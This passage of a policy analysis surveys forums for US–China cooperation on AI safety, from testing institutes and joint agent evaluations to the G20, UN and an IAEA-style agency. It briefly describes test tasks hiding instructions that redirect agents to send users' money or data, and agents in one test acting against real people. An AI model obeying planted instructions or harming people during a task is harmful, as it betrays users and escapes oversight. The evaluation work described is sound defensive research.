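Technical bodies that could do this work already exist, but few include both the United States and China. State-backed AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks, compare methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret.

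The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025). It has no authority over developers. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

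Anyone can read this guidance, including Chinese testers. The members have therefore already decided that some advice on drawing out a model's abilities is safe to publish. Canada's institute has suggested publishing the purpose and method of a test but withholding dangerous data and ways of defeating safeguards. Rivals could follow the same rule when sharing tests with each other.

### What the joint tests found

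The network has published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers languages from Cantonese to Telugu. The third, in 2025, concerned AI agents. The United States did not take part in the second or third.

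*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test. Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers prepared about 160 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to publish a set of messages, one of which contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not hurt anyone.

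The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The highest scores in the earlier test of ordinary conversation were about 99%. The tests used different models and subjects, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

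English scores were slightly higher overall, but the pattern varied by model and task type. With about 160 tasks, chance could move a 40% score by roughly eight percentage points in either direction, so small differences between languages mean little.

Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. One model disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the models were more lenient. A government that relied on automated grading could therefore overestimate how safe an agent is.

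Britain led the other half, on hacking skills. Testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union varied the settings of two open models to see what changed their results. Raising the limit on the text an agent could process and produce from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) barely improved results. Making the models' output more random lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. The simulated computers had technical faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so problems with the test, rather than weak models, may have caused some of the failures.

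The findings on particular models are probably out of date, but the findings on method matter more to rivals. If Washington and Beijing tested the same model with different settings or graders, they could reach different conclusions even if both were honest. They would need to agree on such details before either could use the other's results.

The joint tests also gave some members more control than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the tests, although they may have chosen to do other work. Automated grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and experts in those languages had little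 control over the grading tools.

The network's most useful change would be to invite Chinese institutes to run the same tests on their own computers and compare results. China would hardly accept supplying only translations while others ran the models. Sharing the fraud tasks would disclose little, since they came mainly from public datasets. The main obstacle is political, because CAISI, the American member, promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and the US government might see an invitation as a concession to China. Starting with open-weight models, which both sides can already download, would make the offer easier to defend.

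### The national institutes

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It can't block a model's release, and its leadership is unsettled. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Commerce Secretary had already invited two White House officials to help manage the agency.

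Closer ties to the White House could give the centre's experts more influence, but could also make its findings look political, especially to China. The centre would gain most from a law that fixed its duties and protected its director from sudden dismissal. Foreign partners could then expect to deal with the same institution after an election. A president who wanted direct control of AI policy would have reason to oppose such a law.

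Britain's AI Security Institute, created in November 2023, has tested models for longer than most of its counterparts. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. It has also tested Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, so it could help compare the two countries' systems.

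However, the institute depends on companies' goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September 2026 neither company was going to give the institute its new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. A legal right to test models before companies sell them in Britain would help the institute most, but a developer could respond by releasing its models there later, or not at all. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

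Testing can also cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber work after agents in one of its tests took sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing had resumed by October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Rivals could usefully discuss these security measures, since better containment protects everyone and adds little to a model's abilities.

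Allies can cooperate much more closely than rivals. Britain and Canada plan to exchange information about frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). It is hard to imagine American and Chinese institutes hosting each other's testers at present.

The China AI Safety and Development Association includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies with direct government ties, according to Yaqi Li's prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Those ties give the association's researchers influence in Beijing, but foreign colleagues may wonder whether they speak for themselves. A similar question arises about researchers at an American institute run partly from the White House.

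The association would be a better partner if Beijing named one member as the lead tester, with authority to share methods and results abroad. Several ministries have an interest in AI, and each might want that role for its own institute. Without a lead tester, an American institute could reach an understanding with one Chinese laboratory that the others didn't know about.

### Scientific assessments

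Scientists can also cooperate by reviewing published evidence, which requires no access to secret models. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Its interim version in May 2024 brought together 30 countries, including the United States and China. More than 100 experts wrote the latest edition, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

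The report isn't binding, but it gives both sides a common vocabulary. Xiao took her three categories of risk from it. Its main weakness is that companies may hold the most worrying evidence privately. The report would improve most if developers in both countries gave confidential accounts of accidents and near misses to its writers, who could combine them without naming anyone. Companies might refuse for fear of lawsuits, and Chinese companies would probably need the government's permission.

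The United Nations has a separate scientific panel, which a UN advisory body proposed in 2024 to produce a yearly report on AI's abilities, opportunities and risks. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Washington distrusts the UN as a setting for this work. At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported international oversight.

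The panel could reach many countries that have no testing institute, but it has no power over governments or companies. It would be more useful to rivals if it set up a small group on loss of control and misuse, with scientists from both countries, and kept that group's findings separate from UN debates about regulation. Washington might still object, but it would have less reason to see an assessment of evidence as a step towards global rules.

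### Standards bodies

Technical standards are agreed specifications, such as how to protect a cryptographic device against tampering. The United States and China both take part in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which countries have used to agree on security requirements for cryptography while keeping their own designs secret. Bucknall and colleagues think a similar approach could work for standards on protecting model weights from theft.

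Standards are usually voluntary, but trade rules can give them force. To prevent favouritism, World Trade Organization members must in many cases use international standards instead of domestic ones. This gives each country a reason to promote standards that suit its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of China, which made foreign companies operating there follow telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had promoted. They regard such misuse as the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

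For AI, these bodies should first define an incident. Governments could then compare their records, and Washington and Beijing would have a starting point for deciding what should trigger a warning on their incident channel. They could also agree on a definition without revealing how to build a model. But international standards often take years to develop, and AI changes within months. Britain's institute plans to develop best practice with companies, then use it to inform formal standards. The two powers could likewise start with a provisional definition and use it to inform a formal standard.

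### Track II dialogues

The longest-running US–China talks on AI are an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. The two had held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, when Xiao and colleagues described the talks. Private foundations fund the dialogue, which helps explain how it survived a change of American president and the trade war. It has produced a glossary of how each country defines AI terms in national security. This is a modest result, but negotiators who mean different things by "loss of control" could easily agree on wording and still disagree about what to do.

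The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring scientists together to discuss more technical subjects. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons. A later meeting in Shanghai dealt with AI that deceives people. Many other scientists already work together without a formal dialogue. Bucknall and colleagues found that, since 2017, American AI safety researchers' foreign co-authors had most often been based in China, although most American papers in the field had no foreign authors.

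These contacts can influence officials, but the evidence is thin. On 3 September 2026 Xiao proposed emergency contact points for AI incidents, and three weeks later the two governments agreed on their channel. Bessent and others were discussing accidents at the same time, so the proposal may have made no difference. China Focus finds that, in Washington, participants in Track II dialogues rarely mix with those who brief Congress on AI, so good ideas from the talks could fail to reach decision-makers.

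A regular channel to officials would strengthen the dialogues most. Before each government session, a few participants from both countries could brief the two delegations on what they had agreed on and where they still disagreed. Officials would get technical advice without having to endorse it, and could test a sensitive proposal without formally offering it.

Participants would also need protection. Xiao says that direct meetings have become harder and that researchers worry taking part could affect their future travel or academic exchanges. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. Meeting in a third country can make it easier to get a visa, but it can't stop a government from punishing researchers for their conclusions when they return home.

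## Which diplomatic forums could carry an agreement?

Scientists and testers can compare methods without a treaty, but only governments can promise to warn each other, pass matching laws or limit AI development. They already have many forums for making such promises. An agreement between the United States and China would do best in a forum that includes both countries, makes decisions that bind them, can check their compliance and can act within months.

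| Forum | Do both powers belong? | Do decisions bind? | Can it check compliance? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | No | No | One session a year |
| UN Security Council | Yes, with vetoes | Yes | It can send inspectors | Days, unless a member vetoes |
| AI summits | Both usually attend | No | No | About one a year |
| G20 | Yes | No | No | One summit a year |
| G7 and OECD reporting | Only the United States | No | Companies report on themselves | Months |
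| Council of Europe convention | The United States signed, China did not | Yes, after ratification | Members report on themselves | Years |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Only China | Not yet clear | No inspections announced | Too new to judge |
| Summits on military AI | Both have attended | No | No | One every year or two |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Yes | A new protocol would | No | Talks began in 2014 |

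The Security Council has the strongest formal powers of the possible forums. It can bind every UN member, and it sent weapons inspectors to Iraq in the 1990s. Because the United States and China can each veto its decisions, however, it could act against a dangerous AI project in a third country but not against one of theirs.

### What both powers have been willing to sign

The two governments' signatures show what each will accept in public.

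| Text | Year | United States | China |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Hague call to action on military AI | 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley declaration on AI safety | 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety | 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI | 2024 | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris statement on AI | 2025 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña principles on military AI | 2026 | No | No |
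| New Delhi declaration on AI | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | 2026 | No | Yes |
| G20 Carolina Principles | 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Both powers signed four of these texts, none of which obliges them to do anything specific. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 was backed by 86 countries, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments.

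The New Delhi meeting was part of the series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Successive hosts gradually shifted the focus from safety towards investment and development. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, recalls that at the Paris summit in 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States refused to sign the summit's text. Britain also refused, but because it thought the text did too little about national security.

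The most specific promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, said they would publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. This was a rare case of American and Chinese companies making the same commitment. But nobody checks whether they comply, and Anthropic has since dropped its own pledge to stop training.

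Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It could do most by asking independent experts to compare each company's conduct with the promises it made at the Seoul summit, and to publish the results before leaders arrive. That would need no new treaty or institution. But companies that had fallen short might stay away, and the summits cannot require them to attend.

### The United Nations

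The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call it a rare opportunity while other avenues for cooperation are shrinking.

The Dialogue can't make decisions, so its main product was a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI holds great promise if countries weigh its benefits against its risks; many countries lack the computing power and skills to share in its benefits; developers should respect human rights and protect children; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four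 deals with loss of control or limits on frontier models.

This reflects what most governments wanted. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building up countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Countries with hardly any data centres have more reason to worry about being left out than about a superintelligence escaping from another country's data centres.

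The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. China is much keener on the UN. Yicai reported that at a G20 meeting in September, China also backed the UN for setting AI standards. Beijing can count on more support in the General Assembly than in a club of rich democracies. It may also prefer the UN because a slow, universal forum is unlikely to constrain Chinese companies soon.

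The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but it has no mandate to meet after that unless the General Assembly renews it. Before the Geneva session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a roadmap that would link the yearly sessions and anchor them in the UN. A small working group on AI incidents would be a good use of that continuity, because an escaped agent could next hit hospitals or banks in any country. Washington would be the main opponent, and supporters would probably have to win poorer countries' votes by offering help with computing power and skills, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology.

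### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20 consists of 19 large countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes both the United States and China and has far fewer members than the UN, but it can't compel any of them to act. The United States used its 2026 presidency to discourage new institutions. According to Stan, a White House official said before a ministerial meeting in September that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Canada argued for more attention to public trust and safety.

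The ministers then agreed on a text that every member endorsed. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that it calls on countries to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI. The text itself, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), contains no such request and does not use the term AI. Ministers agreed to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", to rely on existing law where they could, and to cooperate voluntarily.

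The Carolina Principles also leave room for new rules on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". Loss of control over AI is a novel consideration, so a government that wanted safeguards against it could cite the Principles in support.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026. On 30 November, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for 2027. Countries would agree to keep humans in control of AI, disclose risks and incidents, allow independent checks, and use the technology for everyone's benefit (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham had just received a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models. He read part of it to a parliamentary committee (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with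 Andy Burnham*, 2026). The letter also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The United States and China have already moved towards some of these principles through their incident channel and, by Bessent's account, the Shenzhen pledge on military decisions. Independent checks would be the hardest principle to agree on, because Trump's accord with AI companies is voluntary and China has not proposed independent monitors inside Chinese AI companies.

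According to a Politico analysis that the Greek news site Enikos summarised on 4 December, the model for the compact is Gordon Brown's G20 presidency, when leaders strengthened financial regulation after the 2008 crash. In April 2009 Brown's London summit set up the Financial Stability Board, in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for dangers to the world's financial system. The board cannot make law, but its members agree to let one another review how well they follow its standards, and a bad review can alarm investors.

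Agreement was easier in 2009 because banks were already failing and the United States wanted one. Burnham has neither advantage. Politico also found disagreement inside his government, warnings from technology companies and a very tight timetable. In September, Stan described the G20 rules he wanted as something Trump rejects (*'Rise to this moment'*).

Britain has decided to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This also weakens its position, because it will be asking other countries for independent checks that its own law doesn't require. In Burnham's defence, a British law alone would bind few frontier developers, and a quarrel with American companies over it could make Washington less cooperative.

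The Financial Stability Board may be useful. According to Stan, its chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The United States and China are both members, and the US Treasury, which Bessent runs, holds a seat. Britain could ask the board to collect reports of AI incidents at banks and compare how regulators respond. This would cover only finance, and banks would resist publicity about their weaknesses, but nobody would have to create a new body.

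A reference to human control in the Miami communiqué would give Britain something to build on, but expectations should be low. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) quotes delegates who said in July that the Americans were narrowing the agenda to subjects such as immigration, crime and trade. The summit's published themes now include "super intelligence", but in the context of supporting innovation (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026).

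### Clubs that leave one power out

The G7 is easier to lead because its members are all rich democracies. At Évian in June 2026, the heads of American and European AI companies joined its leaders for lunch. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders discussed sharing information about incidents. The leaders' clearest commitments, however, were about protecting children.

The G7's most practical contribution is a questionnaire on how companies follow its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Members wrote the code under the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects and publishes the companies' voluntary reports. It updated the reporting system in May 2026 and is encouraging wider use of its scheme for classifying AI incidents. But the leaders' texts at Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process. The reports would be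 more useful if outside auditors checked them and Chinese developers took part. Chinese companies could do so without China joining the G7, though Beijing might discourage them.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries began signing it in September 2024, and those outside Europe may join. It commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. Members report on their own compliance to a conference of the parties. The treaty exempts activities that protect national security and does not limit how capable a model may be. The United States signed under Biden but is not bound until it ratifies, which Trump's opposition to global rules makes unlikely. The convention could support matching laws on everyday uses of AI among democracies, but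 it was not designed for an agreement with China on frontier models.

China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University (2026) recorded signatures by at least seven more countries on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, which brings the total to at least 36.

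China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Beijing can therefore say that it complements the UN. China has not announced any power for the organisation to test models or inspect data centres. Experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that no Western country had joined, and that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

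The organisation could still matter for safety if it taught members to test the Chinese models that many of them will use. But it would need the United States as a member to carry an agreement between the two powers, and no American government is likely to join a body that China created and hosts in Shanghai.

The United States also has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and minerals. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Some of the experts worried that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would push other countries to choose a side. If an incident then affected both groups, the only forums they shared would be ones where little is decided.

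### Military AI

A separate series of summits deals with the responsible use of AI in war. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in February 2023, and the United States and China both supported its call to action. China declined to support a more detailed blueprint in Seoul the following year. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present accepted a set of principles, and neither the United States nor China did. Support fell as the texts became more specific and relations between the two countries worsened.

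The formal talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. The United States and China both belong to it, as does Russia. Experts began the discussions in 2014. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a resolution on these weapons in a General Assembly committee, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

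China says it favours a ban, but only on weapons that meet all five of its criteria: they kill, act without any human control from start to finish, cannot be switched off, attack indiscriminately, and evolve by themselves in ways people did not expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and banning it would leave China and everyone else free to build drones that choose their own targets.

American policy is also changing. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. A developer that wants to keep its model out of weapons may lose the government as a customer.

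The convention's one encouraging precedent is its 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people. Members adopted it before any army had used the weapons widely, and the United States and China later joined. Armies had other ways to achieve the same ends and disliked the idea of their soldiers coming home blinded. Autonomous drones are much more useful, and nobody has a way to check their software that armies would accept. The talks would do better to start with nuclear weapons, where the United States and China have already affirmed human control, and invite the other nuclear powers to do the same, so that Russia would have to either agree or explain its refusal.

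### What others can do without permission

Countries other than the United States and China have little computing power of their own. According to the UN scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. But other countries do have customers, key suppliers and the ability to write laws.

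The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and restrict their availability in the European market or withdraw them from it. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

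EU rules could change AI companies' incentives because the EU is a market of about 450 million people. A company may find it cheaper to build one model that satisfies those rules than to maintain two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The same rules apply to OpenAI and DeepSeek, so the EU can impose something like matched regulation on American and Chinese companies without either government signing anything. Evidence the European Commission collects about incidents could also inform officials in Washington and Beijing who would never have shared it with each other.

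But a fine would cost a frontier company relatively little. A 3% fine on annual revenue of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, about what OpenAI spent every six or seven days in the third quarter of 2026. Losing the European market would hurt more, but companies can also delay releases there, as Apple did with its AI features in 2024. The law does not cover military uses or research on a model before its release, so a developer could train a dangerous system and use it internally without selling it in Europe. Open-weight models are even harder to keep out, because Europeans can download them from elsewhere.

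Politics also limits how hard Europe can push. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules burden American companies, and many European governments depend on American protection. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's other duties by 16 months.

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much outside pressure it would take to change governments' behaviour. With W = 1 and C = 2, a state's expected payoff is 0.50 if both pause and 0.55 if it races alone. If the other state races, the payoff is −0.19 for racing too and −0.30 for pausing. If outside pressure lowered the payoff from racing by between 0.05 and about 0.11, the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma, in which neither state would gain by breaking a joint pause but each would still race if it expected the other to. A larger reduction would make pausing the better choice whatever the other state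 did.

Outsiders would have to threaten a loss worth 5% to 11% of a safe win. Losing European sales would matter little to a government that expects the winner to dominate the world, but it might matter to one that sees AI mainly as a source of growth and exports. Market pressure therefore works best on the governments that were already least inclined to race for superintelligence.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could use their control over chip supply to help enforce an agreement that Washington wanted, but they couldn't force Washington into one. Nobody can make the best AI chips in large numbers without companies based in these countries. If they refused to supply anyone who broke a safety rule, they could slow all frontier AI development. But they depend on the United States for their security, Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts that Washington controls, and the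 Netherlands has now joined Pax Silica. China already can't buy the most advanced machines, so a new cut-off would fall mostly on American companies. It is hard to imagine Taiwan doing that to the country that protects it.

Middle powers could also act together. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, raised AI with Xi on 17 November and called for coordinated oversight the next day. He proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, though EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) found no mechanism or timetable in Canada's account of the meeting. Washington alarmed such countries in June when it cut off access to Anthropic's best models. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among thinkers outside the United States who wanted their governments to respond.

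The fear of being cut off gives middle powers a reason to pool money, testing staff and buying power, so that they don't depend on a single supplier. But it also gives each of them a reason to seek a private guarantee from Washington. Many Pax Silica members have been asking for reassurance that they will keep their access to American models, which puts them in a poor position to threaten sanctions.

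Countries other than the United States and China could write a treaty alone, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997 after talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons disappointed them. The United States, China and Russia never joined, yet the United States almost entirely stopped using antipersonnel mines for decades. The precedent has limits, because mines were a minor weapon and because Poland, Finland and the Baltic states began leaving the treaty in 2025 out of fear of Russia. A treaty among countries with 10% of the largest AI machines could set a standard for incident reports or for buying tested models, but it would not slow the two countries that build the most advanced models.

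### A nuclear-style agency for AI?

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. The following year, a UN advisory body considered an AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage.

An agency would have some advantages over the present forums. Unlike a yearly meeting of ministers, it could employ permanent inspectors, maintain instruments that both sides trusted and keep records through changes of government. It could also serve countries that will never have their own testing institute.

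The IAEA is a poor model for AI inspections because its full inspections apply only to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this rule would inspect every country except the United States and China. If the agency did inspect them and found a violation, it would report to the Security Council, where the violator could veto any response. An agency could also take years to set up. The IAEA opened in 1957, about three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it, and an AI agency proposed now would not open until the middle of 2030 if it took as long.

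Inspectors would also have little to do until engineers finish the instruments for checking what a data centre computes. This is a reason to develop the instruments first, but an agency that waited until they were ready to start hiring would lose several more years.

American opposition to new institutions makes a global agency very unlikely before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless a severe accident changes his mind. China would probably want the agency under the UN, which Washington would find even harder to accept. Strengthening the existing forums is more likely to succeed but would achieve less. The G20 might agree in 2027 on a short text about human control and AI incidents, and the UN Dialogue might win a longer mandate, but neither step would limit how the United States or China develops AI.

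A joint US–China commission might avoid the disagreement over where to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union created a similar commission in 1972 to deal privately with complaints about their arms limits. An AI version could manage the incident channel, agree on definitions and supervise trials of verification instruments. Washington could accept it because it prefers bilateral arrangements to global rules, and Beijing could treat it as a first step and ask the UN to endorse the results. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues consulted doubted that the UN would achieve much until the two powers cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models.

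The Non-Proliferation Treaty came about in a similar order. Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in 1967, and the other members then bargained for changes, including a stronger promise of disarmament. Countries such as Britain and Canada could prepare now for that stage of an AI agreement by working out what they would want in return for joining. They may not like the draft, because the two powers that write it will probably protect their own lead over everyone else, as the nuclear powers did.
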